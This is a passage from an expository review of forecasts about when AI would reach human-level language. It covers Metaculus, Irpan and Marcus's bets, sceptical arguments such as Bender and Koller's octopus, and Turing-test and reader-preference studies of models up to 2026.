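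Christiano's own forecast for short-horizon tasks can't be scored this way, because he gave no probability and named no test of human-level behaviour. He also left open whether success on such tasks would be enough for transformative AI.

### Statements by company leaders

Company leaders often gave a date when talking about language without quite forecasting human-level language by that date. In March 2022, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, launched a new company, Inflection AI, to let people talk to computers in ordinary language. Allcock (2022) reported in *Inflection AI wants to make it easier for humans to talk* that Suleyman felt AI was "on the cusp" of generating language at roughly human level, and that he said the company would "almost certainly" achieve its goal within five years. The five years, which end in March 2027, applied to the company's goal rather than to human-level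 language. Suleyman's launch statement for the investment firm Greylock said only that people would "soon" be able to speak to computers as they speak to each other.

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI head Sam Altman predicted that computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, by 2026. He didn't say that they would do this as well as a lawyer or a doctor.

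*The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), also opens with company leaders' opinions. One reader objected to using these opinions as evidence, because company heads have to attract investors and benefit from promising fast progress. Suleyman, for example, was promoting a company he had just founded. But the leaders knew about unreleased models, so the dates they predicted may contain real information, though it is hard to separate from advertising.

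### Language or general AI?

Many of the dates that circulated after GPT-3 were for general AI. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, for example, Irpan (2020), a machine-learning researcher who worked on robotics, defined general AI as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95 percent or more of economically valuable work. In 2015, he had given such a system a 10 percent chance by 2045, a 50 percent chance by 2050, and a 90 percent chance by 2070. In August 2020, he moved the first two dates to 2035 and 2045 and kept the third.

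He admitted that the years came from a gut feeling. Part of the change corrected the shape of the old forecast, which had put 8 percentage points of probability a year on 2045 to 2050 and then only 2 points a year until 2070. The new forecast had 4 points a year from 2035 to 2045 and 1.6 a year after that.

Irpan had other reasons for bringing the dates forward. He thought he had underestimated how much research tools would improve. Ten improvements of 26 percent each multiply to a tenfold gain, without any single breakthrough. He had also expected a shortage of labelled data, meaning examples that people have marked with the right answer. The scaling laws he consulted suggested that a model ten times larger needs between 4 and 50 times as much data, and people could not label that much for long. But GPT-3 had learned from web text without anyone checking every sentence. He also now attributed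 65 percent of progress to compute and 35 percent to better ideas, where in 2015 he had split it evenly, and compute can grow faster than the number of researchers.

GPT-3 influenced Irpan's forecast less than the timing suggests. He had already changed his dates before people began experimenting with it, although the experiments prompted him to explain why. He was impressed by how many tasks could be turned into a text prompt, but did not think this justified a radical change to his forecast. He thought learning without labels might work unusually well for language and be much harder for images or robots. In that case, someone who judged general AI by progress in language would be too optimistic.

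Irpan (2024) revised the forecast again, giving general AI a 10 percent chance by 2028 and a 25 percent chance by 2035, two and a half times his previous figure for 2035. He kept the 50 percent date at 2045. He reasoned that general AI would probably come soon if scaling continued to work and would take a long time if it stopped working.

In 2020 Irpan had imagined a popular app, built on a model at least as large as GPT-3, whose revenue would pay for ever larger models. He had thought this unlikely, but by then ChatGPT had made most of it come true. He had also guessed that it would be very hard to make a program that only predicts words act on a user's intentions. But further training on examples of instructions and good responses was enough to make models follow instructions well. After such training, a model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size did better than GPT-3 without it. Irpan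 now put the share of compute at 80 percent.

Another often-quoted forecast of general AI comes from Metaculus. To count, a single system must pass a difficult Turing test, show expertise in many fields and have robotic skills, such as assembling a car from instructions. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the forecasters expected this in October 2031, whereas a year earlier they had expected it in mid-2057. The Decoder attributed the change mainly to progress in language models. Even October 2031 is more than seven years after the median for human-level output.

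People had some reason to treat forecasts of human-level language as nearly equivalent to forecasts of general AI. Turing had proposed conversation as a test of machine intelligence in general, and Irpan mentions a professor who regarded language understanding as "AI-complete", because a machine that understood and answered every question perfectly might as well be a person. In *Forecasting progress in language models*, Barnett wrote that most work, apart from physical tasks, could arguably be turned into a language problem.

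But Barnett also pointed out that a language model predicts what people would write, which may not be the best possible answer. If a text begins by announcing a solution to a famous unsolved problem, the most likely continuation is a crank's attempt, even if a real proof exists. Barnett added that a human-level model might be too expensive for most uses, and that regulation and slow adoption could delay its effects on the economy.

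The table lists the stated dates, with the language forecasts first.

| Forecaster | Made in | What was to happen | Stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters | from September 2021 | Approximately human-level output when tested | 25% by May 2023, 50% by June 2024, 75% by February 2027 |
| Altman | 2021 | Programs read legal documents and give medical advice | by 2026 |
| Christiano | late 2021 | Human-level behaviour on short-horizon tasks | 2031–2041 |
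| Suleyman | March 2022 | People talk to computers in ordinary language | by March 2027, "almost certainly" |
| Irpan | 2015 | General AI: at least 95% of valuable work | 10% by 2045, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2070 |
| Irpan | August 2020 | The same | 10% by 2035, 50% by 2045, 90% by 2070 |
| Irpan | January 2024 | The same | 10% by 2028, 25% by 2035, 50% by 2045, 90% by 2070 |
| Metaculus forecasters, in The Decoder | 2023 | General AI, including robotic skills | median October 2031 |

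Christiano's dates for language-like tasks are later than the Metaculus median for general AI, so the choice of forecaster can matter as much as the choice of measure. People still disagreed about general AI in 2026, after the Metaculus median date for human-level output had passed. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* lists the gap between models' results on well-defined tasks and on messy real-world work among the biggest open questions for forecasters.

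### What language researchers believed in 2022

The people who named dates were mostly enthusiasts, founders or researchers with a particular interest in forecasting. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the wider field of natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and then predicted how many of their colleagues would agree, but they were not asked for dates.

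Only 17 percent of respondents agreed with the survey's strong statement about scaling, that bigger versions of established techniques, with the compute and data that could become available this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP. On average, respondents had predicted that 47 percent would agree, which was the survey's largest error about colleagues' opinions. Their predictions varied widely, so the average does not mean that most of them expected an even split. More than 72 percent thought the field focused too much on scaling.

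A researcher could expect models to write as well as people by 2030 and still disagree with the statement, because some important problem might remain unsolved or the models might need new techniques. The 83 percent figure therefore doesn't show how many researchers rejected human-level language within ten years. In the same survey, 57 percent agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards general AI, a term the survey left undefined.

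Many respondents expected older ideas to return. Half thought that explicit representations of language structure, such as grammar or word senses, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51 percent thought the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would draw on specific results from the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. Michael and colleagues found this surprising, because the most-cited systems of 2022 already used almost no such results.

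Researchers were split on whether language models could understand language. Just over half (51 percent) agreed that some model trained only on text could do so "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and compute. The figure rose to 67 percent for a model that also learned from images or other data. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use the meaning they thought the field should adopt, so some of the disagreement may have been about the word. Only 36 percent believed that text-based tests could measure understanding even in principle, so many researchers would not have accepted a high benchmark score as proof that a model understood language.

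The sample was small and uneven. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 belonged to the target group, researchers with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. They made up about 5 percent of those eligible. If they had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 17 percent would be about 4 points, far too small to explain the gap between 17 and 47. But 37 percent had heard of the survey through Twitter, and 73 percent worked at universities, which could seldom afford to train the largest models. Americans made up 58 percent of respondents, compared with 35 percent of members of the field's professional association. Their overrepresentation matters for the question about understanding, because 61 percent of respondents in the United States agreed, compared with only 31 percent in Europe.

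## Why did sceptics doubt that larger models would be enough?

In the 2022 survey of language researchers, almost half did not agree that a model trained only on text could ever understand language. Sceptics had several separate reasons for doubt. Some predicted that models would get particular things wrong, and those predictions have since been tested on later models. Others made claims about what a model is, or about what "understanding" should mean, which no model's answers could disprove.

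### Can text alone teach meaning?

The best-known theoretical argument is in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They separate form from meaning. Form is whatever anyone can observe of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is the relation between a form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. Understanding is working back from the form to that intention. A language model trains only on form, so they argue that no amount of training can teach it meaning.

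They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns from statistical patterns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has built and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to praise this sort of news, so it sends a compliment. A finds the reply meaningful because she assumes that a person with intentions wrote it. Later, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't offer any useful advice.

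Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

In a second case, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub and is then asked what a certain program will output. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous, because the training data contains nothing about running programs. But they concede an exception for unit tests, which make up some of the code on GitHub and state what another program should return for a given input. They write that a learner could conceivably pick up the meaning of Java from these tests if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

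Ordinary text contains a lot of similar material, such as recipes that describe what happens when a sauce boils, or travel forums where someone asks which bus to take and later reports having arrived. The strongest reply to Bender and Koller builds on this, arguing that people use words in ways that reflect the world, so the pattern of use carries much of the structure of meaning. Similarly, someone who has never seen a map of Germany, but knows the distances between enough pairs of towns, can draw a map with every town in the right place relative to the others. She can't tell which way is north or whether she has drawn a mirror image, but two or three outside facts would settle that. Some philosophers go further and hold that a word's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other words, which is more plausible for "mortgage" than for "red".

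Bender and Koller accept that models learn which words are similar in meaning, but they call this a weak reflection of actual meaning. They also deny that more text would help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This argument is weak, because a learner that has found a rule does not need to memorise the answers. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for the three-digit addition problems in their test and found fewer than 1 percent of them, yet GPT-3 got 80 percent right when it had examples in the prompt.

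Sceptics also pointed to how children learn. In one experiment, infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when the speaker was in the room, but not when they heard Mandarin on television or radio. Toddlers pick up a new word when an adult is looking at the same object as they are, but not when the speaker is hidden behind a screen. These findings are good evidence about children, but they don't show that a machine can't learn language another way. For grammar at least, the results on BLiMP suggest that much can be learned from text alone.

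Bender and Koller's view is hard to test. They predict that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but they don't specify how sensitive, so if a model passes, they can always reply that the test was too easy. Translation raises the same problem. In 2020, researchers were starting to train translation systems on separate texts in two languages, with no translated sentences to link them. Bender and Koller write that if these became as accurate as ordinary systems, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that it might only mean accurate translation doesn't require understanding, so no translation result can count against them.

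The argument also has limited relevance to current models, because Bender and Koller exclude systems that learn from more than form, such as those trained with photographs or with data in which people have marked how sentences relate. Developers have since trained models on images and on people's judgements of their answers. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the dispute grew out of a Twitter discussion in 2018 and has caused "outright confusion". Part of the confusion is that people cite a claim about pure text as if it set a limit on what chatbots can do.

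### Grape juice and a bathing suit

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, looked for mistakes in GPT-3's output. In an August 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, they described giving it the openings of short stories about everyday situations and letting it continue. OpenAI had not given them access, so they borrowed someone else's. They tried roughly 150 examples and published them all.

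In one story that Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 to continue, a thirsty person accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything because of a bad cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis suspected that the wording made grape juice sound like a poison. In another story, the host of a dinner party has a table that is too wide for the doorway. A person would tip the table on its side or take off its legs, but GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half and removing the top. In a third, a lawyer has stained trousers and a clean, stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 wrote fluently but had a poor grasp of reality. Brown and colleagues had already reported that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

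Two years later, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried the prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. In *My Bet*, he scored six of the stories that the original had failed, and the newer model got four right. In its continuations, the legs were taken off the table and the thirsty person cautiously tasted the juice. Alexander gave it half a point for the lawyer, who still wore the bathing suit but had thought about how to explain it to the judge. He also tried nine prompts from Marcus that GPT-2 had failed in January 2020. In one, Marcus had asked how many trophies are on a table if there are two and someone adds another, and GPT-2 had answered five. The newer model got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly Alexander marked the answers.

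Getting a table through a doorway and fending off a bear with sticks are similar problems, since both require knowing what objects can do. A model that had never seen a table solved the table problem. But by then OpenAI had also trained this version on human feedback, so Bender and Koller could say that it had learned from more than linguistic form.

Alexander expected the pattern to repeat, with critics publishing a list of errors and a larger model fixing most of them within a year or two.

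Alexander's experiment was less convincing than it looked. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus reports Davis's objection that Alexander had tested only prompts the old model got wrong, so he could not have seen any that had become worse. Choosing prompts this way makes a model appear to improve even when it hasn't changed. Suppose a model answers every question correctly half the time, at random. On 100 questions, it fails about 50. If it tries those 50 again, it gets about 25 right and seems to have improved from 0 to 50 percent. When Davis reran the full set from the article, he found a much smaller improvement, with fewer bizarre answers but also some new mistakes.

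Marcus also suspected that published examples might end up in the training data. Alexander had tried to rule this out by testing a similar prompt of his own alongside each published example. Davis got GPT-3 to make a new, glaring mistake on his first attempt. He wrote that Sally's cow died yesterday, asked when it would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step", a phrase shown to improve answers. Its answer was that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the cow would be alive again in nine months.

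### What would count as fixing the problem?

Marcus accepted that each model was more likely than the last to get any given example right, but he still saw no sign that they had acquired an internal model of how the world works. He offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander turns down Marcus's bet because he expected the same result as Marcus. The number of failures two people find in a day depends on both how many prompts they try and how good the model is. If they try 300 prompts, they find 90 failures in a model that fails on 30 percent and nine in a model that fails on 3 percent. Nine is still plenty for an article, so Marcus could have won even against a model with a tenth of the error rate. His bet tested only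 whether failures existed, but the disputed forecasts were about how quickly they were becoming rarer.

Alexander's main argument was that the failures of small models are weak evidence about large ones. He put the human brain at 100 trillion parameters, an estimate he himself called irresponsible. By that estimate, GPT-2 was roughly 100,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was roughly 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. He could not see how this showed that a brain-sized system would fail. He had also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old. She scored 73 percent and GPT-3 scored 63 percent, but nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she lacked an essential part of a mind.

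Alexander was arguing against certainty, and he put his own confidence that reasoning emerges from scale at close to 50–50. He then made five predictions, two of which had a date. He gave a 97 percent chance that before 2030 someone would release a language model that was significantly better "by Gary Marcus' admission", and a 66 percent chance of one that made few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning and could, for example, beat a ten-year-old on such questions.

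In substance, the 97 percent prediction has come true. In November 2026, Marcus called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician found with Anthropic's model Claude, "truly, genuinely amazing". The other prediction has three years left. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. A ten-year-old probably couldn't still beat such systems on written questions about tables and doorways, although Marcus has always denied that success on one kind of question guarantees success on another. Nobody agreed in advance which errors would count as embarrassing.

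Alexander's other predictions depend on the arrival of general AI. He gave a 90 percent chance that it would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, and 66 percent that it would do so without the built-in symbolic systems that Marcus recommends. He gave only a 40 percent chance that it would need no further fundamental change.

Alexander did make one bet, about image generators. A reader called Vitor had argued that they could not follow complicated descriptions without a real model of the world. In June 2022 the two agreed on five prompts, such as an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best generator got at least three exactly right, with ten attempts at each prompt. He declared victory after three months, but independent raters accepted only one picture. Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that OpenAI's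 GPT-4o got all five right on 1 June 2025.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but called it stupid, because developers can train a model to handle any prompt they know about. In under an hour, he found half a dozen descriptions that GPT-4o got wrong. One was of a line-up that included a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and all four attempts failed. He predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. That prediction can be tested, although people may disagree about what counts as "easy".

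### The limits of next-token prediction

Brown and colleagues warned in the GPT-3 paper that scaling up any model of this kind might eventually run into the limits of its training objective, and might already be doing so. Training gives every token equal weight, regardless of its importance. It also teaches a model to continue a text, whereas a useful assistant has to act towards a goal. A model trained only on text also has no direct experience of the physical world. They thought scaling would probably have to be combined with other methods, and suggested learning from human judgements, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on images.

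One of Alexander's examples shows how predicting a text differs from answering a question. He gave GPT-3 a sentence in which someone says they grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, and left the model to fill in the language they speak fluently. It put "Spanish", an answer Marcus had marked wrong when GPT-2 gave it. This is quite a good prediction, because Americans rarely tell one another that they speak fluent English. When Alexander asked instead what first language someone from Trenton would most likely have, GPT-3 answered "English". Some of the mistakes that critics collected were sensible continuations of the text and wrong only as answers.

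Developers have since adopted all three suggestions. Human feedback brought especially large gains, and later models also learned from rewards for answers that could be checked. The warning has held up very well as advice, but it is hard to judge as a forecast because developers added the other methods before anyone had established when prediction alone would stop producing gains.

The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that future models would automate routine language tasks and have a large impact, but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. It argued that scaling mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The models of 2026 have refuted that prediction. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that within a couple of months, AI agents settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with proofs or counterexamples that passed a computer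 check. GPT-3 had no weak version of that ability for scaling to improve. But the newer models also had other kinds of training, so the result does not show that size was responsible.

### Earlier enthusiasms

Some sceptics had seen people expect too much of earlier AI methods. In the interview *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (Stanford HAI, 2020), Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, said there had always been such a method in his 30 years in the field. When he was an undergraduate it was explanation-based learning, and later it was expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists. In the 1950s, a program called the Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics, and people thought human-level intelligence must be close. Etzioni called GPT-3 "déjà vu all over again" and thought it could not understand a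 single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does.

Etzioni's interviewer, the logician John Etchemendy, added that GPT-3 had needed 57 billion times as many words as a person meets in a lifetime, which suggested to him that something was wrong with the approach. That figure is far too high, because he mistook 570 billion bytes of training data for 570 billion megabytes. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens are about 210 billion words, or about 210 times his estimate of a billion words in a lifetime. That is still far more than people need to learn a language. Etzioni agreed with him, but said this left open whether GPT-3 was on another route to intelligence, since a Boeing 747 doesn't fly like a bird either.

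Past disappointments are a good reason to lower one's confidence in a new method, but it is hard to choose which past methods to count. Etzioni looked at AI methods since the 1950s and found that each had stalled, while Alexander looked at language models since 2019 and found that each had fixed many of its predecessor's errors. Extrapolating from these records led them to opposite conclusions. Alexander's case was stronger in one respect, because expert systems improved only as fast as people could write rules for them, whereas the loss of language models fell at a steady rate as developers added compute.

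Etzioni did not say when GPT-3's successors would stall, so later models can weaken his comparison but not fully refute it. He also asked whether anyone would want to rely on GPT-3 to take the SAT, though on old SAT analogy questions, at least, it had already scored higher than the average applicant.

### Marcus's list for 2029

At the end of May 2022, after Elon Musk said that he expected general AI by 2029, Marcus offered him a bet of $100,000. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, lists what AI will still not be able to do in 2029, roughly in order from what is easiest for most people to what takes real expertise:

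- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any written proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

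Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that other people raised the stake to $500,000 within days and that Musk did not respond. In June 2024, Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three, which he described as a clarification.

In December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that reused four of the five tasks, all but the cooking. Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI has managed eight of the bet's ten tasks by the end of 2027. He stands to lose $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, so the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he is more than 91 percent sure of winning.

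Of the ten tasks, understanding a novel is the purest test of language. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades forecasts for that year, says that AI could "perhaps" pass this task but could not do as many as four of the ten. That is weak evidence, and the task is loosely defined, because Marcus and Brundage do not say how many wrong answers "reliably" allows. They do require a new novel and no access to reviews, which stops a model from repeating what critics have written. The film task is harder in one respect, because the system also has to know when to laugh.

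"Bug-free" is a very high standard for code. If bugs occur at random, a programmer must average no more than one bug in about 14,000 lines to have an even chance of writing 10,000 lines without one. A model could be better than most professional programmers and still fail. Because the model must write bug-free code reliably, it would need an even lower bug rate.

The outlook for the last task, translating mathematical proofs into a formal language, has changed the most since 2022. After a mathematician objected to the word "arbitrary", Marcus and Brundage settled on a test with 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, in which the proofs rely only on results that formal libraries already contain or that take little extra reading. Even this version is strict, because the system must succeed on all 20, and one that succeeds 95 percent of the time would pass only 36 percent of the time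 (0.95²⁰). But models now do much more than translate other people's proofs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, have verified the proof. Rewriting a finished argument in Lean is usually easier than finding the argument as well, but it is still uncertain whether a system can do it for any 20 papers without a single failure. Marcus ranked this task as needing the most expertise, yet it now looks much closer to being achieved than it did in 2022, while the evidence on novels, which most adults can follow, still supports only a "perhaps".

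Marcus repeated his forecast in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* (Marcus, 2024). In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he also rules out general AI in 2026 and 2027, and writes that no system had managed more than four of the ten tasks in 2025, and that they may have managed none.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) does not mention his 2022 list of five tasks. He stresses that Alpöge guided the model for months, and he doubts that current AI could have solved the problem alone. The work also relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which has no equivalent in medicine or business. He compares the result to Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was astonishing but did not carry over to much else. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods with a formal check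 would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. That is a fair point about how the models learned, and it also means that turning written proofs into formal ones was always the task on his list that AI was most likely to manage.

In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published nine days before those comments, Marcus allows that models may be getting more reliable but doubts that they are improving fast enough to justify the trillions that companies are investing. In 2022 he had said that models would go on failing because they had no genuine understanding of the world. Investors can check the newer claim against error rates and profits, but they can't test the older one that way, because Marcus could accept every improvement in a model's answers and still deny that the model understood them.

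## Have language models reached human-level language?

Forecasters used four measures of human-level language, and two of them need little new evidence. Models were already better than people at predicting text before GPT-3 appeared, and the leading models' scores on many benchmarks are now too close to tell the models apart. It is harder to say whether a model can pass for a person in conversation or do language work as well as a professional, because the answer depends on who is judging and how closely they look.

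### Conversation

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online game in which a judge chatted with one partner and decided whether it was a person. With their best prompt, GPT-4 passed as a person in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 20 percent for GPT-3.5 and 22 percent for the 1960s chatbot Eliza. Real people passed in 66 percent. Suspicious judges reject many humans too, so the scores depend on how suspicious the judges are as well as on the model.

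Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen then switched to a three-party version, which removes much of this problem. The judge exchanges messages with a person and a program at the same time and must say which is the person. A program that nobody can distinguish from a person would win half the games. Jones and Bergen released their first results in 2025 and published them in May 2026, together with a longer replication. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that 126 students and 158 online participants played the five-minute games, and 205 other people played 15-minute ones. Some models were told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang.

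| System | Instructions | Chosen as the person, 5 minutes | Chosen as the person, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 36% | not tested |
| Eliza | Fixed rules | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Older model, for comparison | 21% | not tested |

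Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73 percent of the time. This means GPT-4.5 was still distinguishable from people to some extent, because a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73 percent of the time. Judges tended to choose whoever made typing errors, didn't know things and answered informally, and the persona apparently matched that description better than the real people did. LLaMa's 56 percent is closer to Turing's standard of being indistinguishable from a person, since guessing would give 50 percent.

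Some judges were poor at identifying the person. In the five-minute games, 23 percent of verdicts named Eliza as the person. If attentive judges never made that mistake and the rest guessed, 46 percent of the judges were guessing. Guessing pulls every result towards 50 percent, so it cannot explain GPT-4.5's 73 percent, but it makes a result near 50 percent easier to achieve.

GPT-4.5 depended heavily on its persona, winning only 36 percent of its games when the prompt merely said that this was a Turing test. Bergen concluded, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so. On this view, the researchers who wrote the persona deserved part of the credit.

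A Finnish experiment from May 2026 removed most of that help. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their experiment to a model and asked it to write the prompt. The model proposed the persona of a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who used incomplete sentences, forgot details, and avoided lists and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, and gave the prompt to ChatGPT 5.2.

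The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the model would fail. Finnish makes up much less of the training data than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In earlier research with the same kind of game, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns. But of the 36 judges, 17 chose correctly in the end, 16 chose wrongly, and 3 were too unsure for their answers to be counted.

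Colloquial Finnish often misled the judges. In their explanations, they cited it as the sign of a human in 23 of the 178 rounds of questions, and they were right in 2 of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. One judge picked an answer with a missing comma and a slang verb form over the human's answer, which advised a ten-year-old to take up exercise and buy Bitcoin at 18. Judges did better when they tested known weaknesses of language models, and slightly better than chance when they asked about memories, feelings and tastes.

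With only 36 games, a result near chance is weak evidence that judges can't do better, because the margin of error allows for judges who are right about two thirds of the time. Matching answer lengths also removed a clue judges might normally have. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but everyone played judge and respondent at once, and the typical judge asked only five questions.

Some people are harder for models to imitate than others. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model handled the slang and facts of the sport but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people and 19 models chatted in groups of four for three minutes, and every participant, human or not, had to name the humans. Models were mistaken for people only some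 of the time. Speech is even harder for models. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who listened to spoken dialogues classified them correctly 73 percent of the time, while AI models that judged the same dialogues averaged 45 percent.

Larger experiments are beginning to replace these small ones. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected 72,191 judgements from 1,916 people and ten AI judges for *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans*. Their three language tasks were conversation, word association and image description.

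### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

A much stricter test is due by the end of 2029. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by then. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people by text for two hours per candidate, for a total of 24 hours. The computer and the people may invent their life histories, so a judge can't identify the computer by checking facts about a candidate's past. In the tests by Jones and Bergen, the judge had at most 15 minutes for both partners together.

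To pass, the computer must be called human by at least two of the three judges. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. Even a computer no different from the people could easily fail this second condition in a single trial. It would have the same chance as each of them of finishing in the top half, and would pass somewhat more often than not because ties count in its favour. But a session includes at least three trials, and Kurzweil can call for sessions before the final one if he raises the money.

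Earlier claims of success have not settled the bet. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil found it lacking, and Kapor answered "Not at all" when asked whether the test had been rigorous enough. *How hard should the Turing test be?* reports that Kurzweil expects a long period of doubtful claims before a convincing one.

The bet is still open. In answer to Matthew Barnett's 2020 Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?*, 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. The page also shows a related question about a long, adversarial Turing test with well-informed judges, whose median date was May 2029. A date that late suggests that these forecasters did not think passing as human in a few minutes of chat was equivalent to doing so for two hours with an expert. The Finnish results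 support them, because the judges who did best probed the models' technical weaknesses, and a panel chosen for this bet would presumably spend much of its time doing the same.

### Prose that people prefer

Judges in a Turing test look for signs of a machine, whereas editors and readers usually care more about whether the text is good. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, the usual professional degree for creative writers in the United States. Both wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The judges, 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 other college-educated readers, saw two excerpts without knowing who had written them. They chose the better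 one and the one closer to the author's style.

The researchers first gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the human writers, with some examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one at a time.

The results appear in the paper as odds ratios. For writing quality, the MFA-trained readers' ratio was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. That sounds more lopsided than it was. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, and because one of the two must win, this squares the ordinary odds. If a reader chooses the model's text with probability p, then

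odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

A ratio of 0.13 therefore means the MFA-trained readers chose the model's text about 27 percent of the time. The table converts the other ratios the same way.

| Readers | Prompted model: style | Prompted model: quality | Fine-tuned model: style | Fine-tuned model: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| Other college-educated | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

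With ordinary prompting, professionals usually preferred the human text, while other readers slightly preferred the model's. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the model's. A closely related study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), reports that experts preferred the human text 82.7 percent of the time, but it counts majority votes. If three readers each prefer the human text 73 percent of the time, a majority of them will prefer it in about 82 percent of cases, so the two figures may reflect about the same preference.

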